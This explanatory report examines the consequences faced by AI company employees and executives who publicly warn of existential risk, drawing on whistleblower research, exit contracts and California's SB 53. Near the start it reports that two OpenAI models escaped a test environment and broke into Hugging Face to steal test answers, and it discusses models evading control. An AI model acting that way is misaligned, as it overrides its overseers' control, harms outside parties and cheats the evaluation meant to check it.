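# What happens to AI company employees and executives who publicly warn of existential risk

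## Who has publicly warned of catastrophe from AI, and what counts as a consequence?

Since 2023, researchers and executives at the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said publicly that the technology they build could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control of its own affairs. Some resigned in order to say so, while others kept their jobs, including several who run the companies. There is little evidence of how the warnings have harmed or benefited these people and their organisations, and most of it concerns people who were already well known.

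Existential risk here means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A frontier AI company trains the most capable AI models. The most important ones in these events are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Meta, which owns Facebook. A public warning is a statement, made under the speaker's own name or in a signed letter, that AI development could cause catastrophe.

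People who build AI mostly fear the combination of misalignment and recursive self-improvement, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Misalignment means that a system's goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that appear only once the system has more autonomy. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems take over the work of designing and training their successors. A flawed system is an engineering problem if people can inspect it, switch it off and retrain it. The fear is that a flawed system will build the next one, which will build the next, faster than anyone can check what each has inherited. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. Many people in the industry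 took this as a sign of what could come, but security experts told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that such incidents call for tighter oversight, not panic.

People in the field often state their p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios collected several in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has said 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These estimates cover different events, since Hubinger's is limited to extinction within a decade and Amodei's may include outcomes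 short of extinction. They are better evidence of how worried the speakers are than of how likely catastrophe is, because there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds. Axios points out that inside a laboratory a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

### A short chronology

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recounts most of the episodes that drew wide attention. With two additions, they are:

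- 1 May 2023: Hinton announces that he has left Google, at 75, so that he can speak freely about the dangers of AI.
- 30 May 2023: the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a one-sentence statement on extinction.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend), leave the company.
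- 4 June 2024: thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
- 9 February 2026: Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril".
- 28 July 2026: employees of several frontier companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,324 signatures within days, according to Willison (2026).
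- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigns from Anthropic and accuses it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported.

### The statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence statement. The signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories.

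Who signed the statement mattered more than how many did. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, Anthropic's president, and Microsoft's chief technology officer. Academic signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and those who wrote the standard textbook on AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and no leader of Meta had signed.

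On the web page for the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explained that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to remove this obstacle. They also wanted to create common knowledge among worried experts, so that each would learn that the others were worried too, and would know that the others knew it.

The sentence is brief and gives no date, no probability, no account of how the extinction would happen and no demand on any company, so people who disagreed about all of those could sign it. Its brevity also meant that signing carried little risk. An OpenAI researcher who signed was agreeing in public with OpenAI's chief executive. If nobody at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic suffered for signing, that is weak evidence about what happens to an employee who contradicts management. A researcher at Meta would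 have taken a greater risk by signing.

### Four kinds of warning

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger. Most of the warnings in the chronology involve neither a leaked document nor a crime, though people usually associate whistleblowers with one or the other. Whom an employer can punish, and for what, depends a good deal on the form of the warning.

People who issue a warning when they resign can no longer be fired, but they can still lose money the company owes them or controls. They may also be bound by contract terms that outlast the job, and the warning may affect how the next employer sees them. Some resignation statements are courteous, while others criticise the employer. *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (Neowin, 2023) reproduces a post in which Hinton wrote that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without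 considering the effect on Google, and that "Google has acted very responsibly". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports Leike's criticism of his employer's priorities.

Coxon went further and wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. But Coxon disclosed no model design or test result and alleged no illegal act in the text, which *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints. The closest Coxon came to inside information was the remark that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press "express fear privately". That may embarrass a company, but it only describes colleagues' opinions. News outlets still called Coxon a whistleblower, which shows how loosely people use the word.

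A current employee who posts a warning risks losing their job. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger publicly backed the warning and added that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Lichtenberg reports that two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Hubinger's remark about the missing plan comes closer to a disclosure than anything Coxon wrote, because someone in Hubinger's position would know whether a plan existed. It is still a judgement about the company's readiness that an informed outsider might also have reached, rather than a leaked secret.

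A collective letter spreads exposure over many people and lets some stay anonymous. On the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, a GitHub user copied its list of signatories. That copy (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly a quarter of the early signatories therefore withheld their names, though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within about a day. The list doesn't include their reasons, but some may have feared their managers and others public attention.

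Open letters with many signatures tend to be vague. The frontier lab employees who signed one such letter asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development if necessary, but they didn't mention extinction or reveal any secrets. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) said he would have preferred blunter wording but thought it would have lost signatures. The June 2024 letter is more relevant here because its signatories asked companies not to punish people who disclose confidential information about risk after other channels have failed.

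An executive's statement is different again. A chief executive answers to a board and investors and has wide authority over what the company makes public, so the idea of a leak hardly applies. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). That statement is close to company policy when Altman makes it, whereas from an engineer it would be dissent or at least opinion.

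Executives are therefore less likely to be punished for their warnings and more likely to be disbelieved. Critics suspect them of wanting regulation that suits them, or of advertising how powerful their products are. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the July letter, answered that charge on his personal blog. His post, *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026), vouches for the sincerity of every signatory he knows, which is decent evidence about those signatories but not about the chief executives.

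### What could follow from a warning

The most obvious harm to the speaker is dismissal. An employer can also pass someone over for promotion or move them away from the work they care about. Retaliation is harm that an employer does to someone because that person raised a concern. Some retaliation affects pay, which at AI companies includes equity, meaning shares or something like them. Employees have already earned their vested equity, but they normally lose unvested equity when they leave. Some retaliation involves contracts, such as a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a person to criticise the company.

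A public warning can help or hurt the speaker's reputation, since some people may see them as an honest expert and others as a "doomer", a usually hostile label for someone who thinks catastrophe is likely. A warning can also bring job offers, money for a new organisation, or a hearing from legislators, and a fair account must include these benefits.

A public warning could affect the company's hiring, investment, and relations with customers and governments, and each effect could help or hurt it. Recruits may avoid a company whose own staff call it reckless, or may prefer one where staff can say so and keep their jobs. Investors may see a risk to their money, or a sign that the product is about to become very powerful. Officials may restrict a company that admits the danger, or ask its advice.

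A further consequence is the chilling effect, in which people who were not punished themselves stay silent after seeing what happened to others. It is the hardest of these consequences to count because it consists of things people did not say.

It also matters whether a loss resulted from the warning or from resigning. Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The equity may have been worth a lot, but he would have lost it even if he had resigned that day without saying anything. This doesn't settle whether the warning itself had consequences for him.

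### The missing comparison

The silent colleague in that example is imaginary, and this is the basic difficulty with nearly all the evidence. To say that a warning damaged someone's career, we have to compare how they fared after giving it (Y₁) with how they would have fared had they stayed silent (Y₀). The effect of the warning is Y₁ − Y₀, but only one of the two ever happens for any one person, so nobody can observe both.

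The natural substitute is to compare people who warned with people who did not. That comparison mixes two quantities:

*average outcome of those who warned − average outcome of those who stayed silent = average effect of warning on those who warned + the gap that would have existed anyway*

The last term is selection bias, the error that arises when the cases studied differ from those left out. It is probably large here. Dawn Song signed the 2023 statement as a professor at Berkeley, and by July 2026 was a vice-president for AI research at Meta, whose leaders had not signed. This is weak evidence that signing does no harm, because the Center for AI Safety described Song in 2023 as the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy, and someone with that record will get good offers whether or not they sign. Hinton's case is even less useful for predicting what would happen to a 27-year-old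 engineer, because he was 75 and already famous.

Cases like these probably make warning look safer than it is. People speak up more readily when they have savings, a reputation or another job offer. AI companies were also expanding quickly in these years, so a researcher who found good work after a warning may have found it despite the warning. Harm can also go unreported, because a rejected applicant seldom learns the reason and someone who has signed a non-disparagement agreement may not be free to complain. News coverage, however, makes warning look more dangerous, because reporters cover a dismissal that follows a warning but not an uneventful year in the same job.

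Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, divided the number of signatures from each company on the July 2026 letter by its staff count on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its DeepMind laboratory, or about 4% for the three combined. The other 96% include people who disagreed, people who never saw the letter and people who were afraid to sign it, and there is no way to distinguish these groups from the signatures alone.

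Similar warnings can get very different amounts of attention. Leike's 2024 resignation post drew 6.1 million views and Coxon's drew more than 100 million, though Lichtenberg considers the two nearly identical. He attributes the difference largely to timing, because the American public had turned against the building of data centres by September 2026. He adds that a post can spread simply because it is already spreading.

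The effects of a warning are even harder to isolate for organisations. There are only a handful of frontier companies, and warnings tend to coincide with the events that provoke them. The July letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Coxon resigned while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Any applicants or investors who changed their minds about either company that summer may have been reacting to the warning, the other event, or both.

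## What happens to whistleblowers in other industries?

Too few AI employees have given public warnings for anyone to calculate how often employers punish them. But researchers have studied what happened to thousands of people who reported fraud, waste and danger elsewhere. Their estimates of the share who suffered for reporting vary from about 8% to more than 80%, largely because the researchers found whistleblowers in different ways.

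### Corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reports one of the highest figures for harm to whistleblowers' careers. The researchers started from shareholder lawsuits, excluded those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for small sums, and read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had first exposed the fraud. It was an employee in 27 cases, and more than a third of these employees concealed their identity. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person lost the job, quit under duress or had to accept significantly altered responsibilities.

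The percentage is correct, but it represents 14 of 17 cases, and one executive appears in the list more than once. Some of the 14 are also odd examples of retaliation. Weston Smith, a vice-president of HealthSouth, received a 27-month sentence. Carl Vogel resigned as chief executive of the telecoms company ICG after making it disclose its problems, and within a year he was running another company.

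In 29% of the named cases, the employee had sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired the employee for complaining internally or the employee had exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired. They write in their introduction that the employees "allege" the harm, but later state it as fact.

### Surveys of whole workforces

Surveys of ordinary employees find much lower rates. The Merit Systems Protection Board, an American agency that hears federal employees' appeals, got responses from more than 40,000 of them in a 2010 survey. The board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) reports that 11% had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, and about a third of those did not report it. Of those who reported it, 42.5% said others had identified them as the source.

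Among identified sources, 44% said that nothing happened to them and 7% said that management gave them credit. Another 21.6% reported an actual reprisal and 13.3% a threat. When a differently worded question asked about reprisals and threats together, 36.2% reported experiencing them. If the unidentified sources suffered nothing, about 9% of everyone who made a report suffered an actual reprisal. The results were slightly better in an earlier survey, from 1980. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) reported that 55% of identified sources believed nothing had happened to them, and about 11% said they had received credit.

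The management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli have worked on this question for decades. In *Whistle-Blowing*, Near and Miceli (1996) reviewed the evidence for two popular beliefs, that whistleblowers are crackpots and that most of them suffer retaliation. They complained that poor communication between academic fields was keeping myths alive. Miceli also co-wrote a survey of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct at their companies. Only about 8% said they had experienced retaliation, according to *Whistle-blowers face retaliation*. That rate is probably close to a minimum, since companies employ internal auditors to look for misconduct.

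The rate is higher for American workers in general. Constantine Cannon's *Whistleblower Retaliation on the Rise* summarises a survey by the Ethics Resource Center, a non-profit, in which 22% of those who reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 15% in 2009. ECI's *Increasing Employee Reporting Free From Retaliation* (2015) gives a rate of 4% for companies with the most effective ethics programmes and 53% for companies without effective ones. Some of that gap may exist because employees who have suffered retaliation are unlikely to think well of their company's ethics.

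### Jobs and income afterwards

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, followed people who sued under the False Claims Act. This American law lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Of 897 employees who had first complained inside the company, 37% said it fired them, 16% reported harassment and about 20% reported no retaliation. The result is close to that of Dyck and colleagues, but the figures come from the employees' own lawsuits, and plaintiffs have an incentive to mention retaliation.

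Later outcomes were less bleak. Dey and colleagues traced 89 of the whistleblowers through a professional networking site and found that they spent an average of 1.1 years between jobs. The next job was better than the old one for 31%, equivalent for 21% and worse for 10%. Another 21% became self-employed, and the remaining profiles had too little information to judge. About a third changed industry. These figures have no comparison group, and people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep an online profile.

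To estimate lost income, the researchers matched 86 of the whistleblowers with colleagues of similar age and position at the same companies. The whistleblowers later lived in neighbourhoods where the median income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower, a difference of up to $6,500 a year. Neighbourhood income is a crude substitute for a person's own pay, since someone who takes a large pay cut without moving shows no loss. The matched colleagues may also have known nothing about the fraud, so the comparison is an imperfect estimate of what the whistleblowers would have earned if they had stayed silent.

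Dey and colleagues compare this loss with an expected reward of about $140,000, which they calculated by multiplying the 18.5% chance of a settlement, the average settlement of $3.8 million and the whistleblower's typical 20% share. This reward would cover more than twenty years of the estimated loss, but it is an average of a few people who receive a great deal and many who receive nothing.

The paper finds that the income losses fell on rank-and-file staff and middle managers. The researchers' shorter summary, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, instead includes middle managers among those who escaped substantial costs. Little is known about senior people, because only six of the 89 came from upper management. None of the six moved to a job clearly as good as their old one.

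The evidence of blacklisting is mostly testimony. Dyck and colleagues mention Ted Beatty, a trainee at the energy company Dynegy, who could not find another job and left town. They also quote the lawyer of James Bingham, an assistant treasurer at Xerox, who said Bingham would never again get a job in corporate America. *Costs of Whistleblowing*, a study carried out between 2016 and 2018, drew on interviews with 58 whistleblowers and a survey of 92, and found significant tangible and intangible costs. Because it set out to measure losses among people who had left their jobs after speaking out, it can describe how severe those losses are but cannot establish how common they are among whistleblowers.

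### Does fear of retaliation keep people quiet?

Employees seem to report less when they expect a heavier penalty for it. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly but do not change how dangerous a workplace is. After the increases, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties against companies also rose, so at least some of the additional complaints had merit. The effects were concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. This is some of the best evidence of a chilling effect, because it counts complaints that people would otherwise not have made.

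Fear is not the only reason employees hesitate to report wrongdoing. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) notes that they also doubt that regulators will investigate. In the 2010 federal survey, 97% of respondents said that a danger to people's lives would be important in deciding whether to report something, and only 16% said the same of a cash award.

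Miceli, Near and Dworkin warn in *A Word to the Wise* that the factors people say would influence their decision to blow the whistle may differ from those that do. They also argue that threats fail to deter many whistleblowers and push some towards the press, as happened with Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco industry. An expected penalty can still reduce the total number of reports, even if a threat makes a few determined people go public.

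### Why the rates differ

Suppose that 1,000 people raise concerns at work and their employers punish 200 of them, so the true rate of punishment is 20%. Most of the 1,000 never become publicly known. But people who have lost their jobs may sue or talk to a reporter, since they have less to lose by it. Suppose that 10% of the punished become publicly known, compared with 0.5% of the others. These numbers are invented.

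| | Punished | Not punished | Total | Share punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised a concern | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Became publicly known | 20 | 4 | 24 | 83% |

A researcher working from news reports would find 24 whistleblowers, 20 of whom had suffered. Every story would be true, but the resulting rate would be four times too high. If the punished are *k* times as likely as the others to become known, then:

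*odds of punishment among known cases = k × odds of punishment among all cases*

In the example, *k* is 20, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 5 to 1. If *k* were 5, the researcher would find a rate of 56%.

Reprisals were reported by 21.6% of identified civil servants, compared with 82% in the fraud cases, and some of that difference is probably real. Publicity alone would explain it only if cases with a reprisal were about 17 times as likely to become public as cases without one, which seems too high. A large fraud can cost a company tens of millions of dollars and put its executives in prison. The civil servants most often complained about waste in a badly managed programme, and they mostly went to a supervisor. Only 0.6% of those who had seen wrongdoing went to the news media.

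Workforce surveys are also biased in the other direction, because they miss people the employer has already fired. The Merit Systems Protection Board thought it odd that anyone in its sample reported being fired, since they could only have received the questionnaire after returning to government work.

Dyck and colleagues think that even their figures understate how much whistleblowers suffer, because employees who expected the worst presumably kept quiet. An employee who raises a concern internally will still more likely than not escape punishment, but one who publicly accuses a large employer of fraud probably won't.

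### What is different about AI warnings

Like the fraud cases, warnings about AI from insiders are public, but most of them allege no crime. This should make speaking out less risky, because the company has no fine to fear and its own chief executive may have said something similar. The research offers only limited support for this. *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing*, a study of management accountants, found no relationship between the type of wrongdoing and retaliation, contrary to earlier work. But it dealt only with financial fraud, so it is weak evidence about warnings that allege no wrongdoing. Speakers who allege no crime also can't expect a share of a settlement, and whistleblower statutes may not protect them.

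Many AI employees give their warnings as they resign, and the main dangers they face are blacklisting and losing money. Blacklisting could be more damaging than in most industries because there are so few frontier companies, although researchers can also work for universities, start-ups or non-profits.

People who have moved to such places may be more like the stock analysts in the fraud study, who did not work for the companies they exposed. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that speaking out harmed these analysts' careers. But half of the 20 analysts who revealed a fraud already had a top ranking in their profession, compared with about 10% of other analysts covering the same companies, so the finding may reassure a famous scientist more than a junior engineer.

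AI researchers have scarce skills in a booming industry, so losing a job should harm them less, and they would probably find another much sooner than the year that Dey and colleagues found. But scarce skills may also make retaliation more likely. *Correlates of Whistle-Blowers' Perceptions of Organizational Retaliation* (Parmerlee, Near and Jensen, 1982) surveyed people who had filed complaints of employment discrimination and found that organisations were more likely to retaliate against those they valued for their age, experience or education. AI researchers may also have far more money at stake in unvested equity than the False Claims Act whistleblowers had in salary.

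Whistleblowers seem to face less retaliation when others support them. Parmerlee and colleagues found more retaliation where a case lacked public support. In a study of 3,288 employees of an American military unit, Miceli, Near and two colleagues found that whistleblowers with less backing from others in the organisation suffered worse retaliation, according to INFORMS, which published the study. AI researchers who warn of catastrophe have had an unusual amount of such backing, as Coxon did from former colleagues.

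In the survey of internal auditors, those who complained anonymously and were later identified were more likely to face retaliation than those who complained openly. If the same is true at AI companies, the anonymous signatories of the July 2026 letter could be worse off if their names leak than if they had signed openly.

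## What can an AI company's contracts take away, and what does the law protect?

An AI company can make a public warning cost employees money without firing them, because much of their pay is equity and the company sets the rules on when they own it and when they can sell it. In one notorious case, the company also decided what employees had to sign to keep their equity. The law mostly protects people who report a crime or a breach of regulations. It offers much less protection to someone who warns that a legal project could end in catastrophe.

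### How pay and contracts fit together

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57%, or $245,000 to $317,000, is equity. Over four years, that equity would be worth about $1 million to $1.3 million at the original share price, and more if the company's value rose. People who report their pay may not be typical, but equity is a large part of what these engineers stand to lose.

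A new employee signs a confidentiality agreement promising not to reveal what they learn at work, and it normally still applies after they leave. Their equity vests in instalments, often over four years, and anyone who resigns early gives up the unvested part, as Coxon did.

Even vested equity can be hard to sell. Shares in a privately held company don't trade on a stock exchange, and employees of frontier companies have been able to sell only at certain times. OpenAI has paid people in profit participation units, which are claims on future profits rather than ordinary shares. A former employee can therefore have several years' salary tied up in a company they might want to criticise.

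When an employee leaves, the company may offer a further agreement with a non-disparagement clause, usually in exchange for severance pay. The clause restricts criticism of the company, even when all the facts behind it are public. A confidentiality agreement restricts the disclosure of information, so a researcher bound by one can't publish an unreleased test result but can still say that superintelligence might kill everyone. It would hardly have affected Coxon's resignation post, but a non-disparagement clause could have forbidden most of it.

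### OpenAI's exit agreement

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers said that departing employees could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned, if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement or signed and then broke it. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who exposed the terms. Piper reported that the agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging that it existed broke it. Gizmodo reported that some people had only a week to decide whether to sign.

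Severance agreements ordinarily offer the employee extra money, but OpenAI was offering to let people keep equity that was already theirs. Because a contract generally requires each side to give something of value, a court might have refused to enforce the promise of silence. But a former employee would have had to risk losing the equity and pay a lawyer to find out.

Daniel Kokotajlo took that risk. He worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting, and resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that on 11 May he confirmed in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum, that he had refused to sign, and that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. (AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that supports AI company insiders who want to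 raise concerns.)

News outlets estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million. If both figures are right, losing it would have left the family with $300,000 to $350,000. Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI in future, that he wasn't sure yet what he would say, and that media attention scared him a little. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

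Vox published Piper's investigation on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. The company then confirmed this in a memo to former employees. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from those they had already signed, except where the clause was mutual.

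Altman also said he had been unaware of the provision, Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Vox then obtained documents containing such provisions. Altman had reportedly signed some of them, as had OpenAI's chief strategy officer and its former head of personnel. The chief operating officer had reportedly signed the non-disclosure agreement. The signatures don't prove that the executives read the provisions, but they make it hard to believe that an overzealous lawyer lower down in the company created the policy.

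Kokotajlo appears to have kept the money. His case is weak evidence of what would have happened to someone who refused quietly, because OpenAI changed course only after heavy publicity. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements. Only five have disclosed that OpenAI released them. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that everybody had signed until Kokotajlo refused. Outsiders can't check this, because people who signed could not say so, and anyone who refused had little reason to announce it.

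Altman's statement that OpenAI never cancelled any equity may well be true, but it is only a partial defence. If hundreds of people believed the threat and kept quiet, the company had no need to carry it out, so the lack of cancellations could mean that the clause was an effective deterrent.

OpenAI's promises were also voluntary. AIWI quotes the legal publication Lawfare, which pointed out that the law still allowed any frontier company, including OpenAI, to propose similarly broad terms in future.

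### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer, organised the letter that appeared on 4 June 2024. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story and represented the group without charge. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the signatories argued that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections would not help, since those focus on illegal activity and the law did not yet regulate many of the risks they feared. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

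1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let current and former employees raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
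4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the most demanding, because a company would have to tolerate a breach of its own confidentiality agreement. The signatories limited it by accepting that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted people to remain free to go to the public.

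Thirteen people signed the letter, seven of them by name. Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did: Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who still leads a research team there. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* noted. The sample is tiny, but it is consistent with people being more careful when they have a job to lose. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, endorsed the letter from outside the companies.

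The companies have gone furthest on the first principle. OpenAI had promised to drop its standard non-disparagement terms shortly before the letter came out. In July 2024, after people on LessWrong pointed out similar terms in Anthropic's severance agreements, co-founder Sam McCandlish said Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June. He also said the company would not enforce existing ones and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

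Companies have moved more slowly on the other principles. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline when the letter appeared, but the signatories wanted a route to regulators and independent experts, which a company's own hotline doesn't provide. No frontier company appears to have accepted the fourth principle.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, scores companies on whether they have stated that their agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. In its January 2026 scores, Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI 0. A zero means that the company had disclosed no such protection, but doesn't show that it had silenced anyone.

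### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower law by deterring employees from talking to regulators.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone, including private as well as listed companies, to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. A contract that could discourage people from reporting is enough to break the rule, even if the SEC finds no employee who stayed silent or suffered for speaking. Gitau and colleagues note that the SEC has repeatedly used the rule against such contracts. This is unusual, because most whistleblower laws only help after an employer has punished someone for speaking up. They do nothing for the larger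 number of people who read their contract and decide to say nothing.

The rule is also narrow. It would help an OpenAI employee who thought the company had misled investors about safety, but not one who thought it was building something lethal and being honest with investors, or one who wanted to tell a newspaper.

The SEC has not disclosed whether it acted on the complaint. Five senators wrote to Altman that July, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that could penalise employees who raise concerns. In August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to ask about any SEC investigation and changes to the agreements.

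### A lawful training run that might be catastrophic

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco is helping a frontier company prepare its next training run, which breaks no law. The engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the resulting model will escape the company's control and kill a very large number of people. The managers have listened to this concern and decided to go ahead. The table shows how far the main laws and proposals would help the engineer as of September 2026.

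| Law | Status | Covers a danger that breaks no law? | Protects a warning to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, for some staff and some dangers | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed federal law | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force | Generally no | Yes, under narrow conditions |

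Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. The United States has no general whistleblower statute that would forbid dismissing someone for publicly warning of existential risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only by government employees. Federal protections for private employees mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as defrauding shareholders.

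California's general law is broader. It protects any employee who reports to a government agency or a manager what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. But our engineer has no violation to report. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, contrasts California's law with New York's, which also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer with the same worry might therefore be better protected in New York than in San Francisco, where most of this work happens.

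### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 LawAI listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed that mark, though the list has probably grown since.

The statute protects a person who reports a catastrophic risk that involves no breach of the law only if that person is a "covered employee". The text reproduced by FindLaw defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of a model that leads to harm. A member of the safety team would probably qualify, but an engineer who keeps the training run going might not.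 LawAI thinks that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, that a narrow one could include only part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors do not qualify, though companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

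The danger must also meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

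Extinction easily passes the threshold of 50 deaths, and the engineer's scenario involves a model evading control. It is harder to show reasonable cause to believe that the danger is "specific and substantial". The statute does not say whether a 5% chance is enough, and the engineer would have little beyond expert judgement to support the figure. LawAI worries that the difficulty of calculating such risks will keep people quiet. The statute also requires a single incident, which might be impossible to identify in some of the worst outcomes, such as people gradually losing control of their future as AI systems took over one institution after another.

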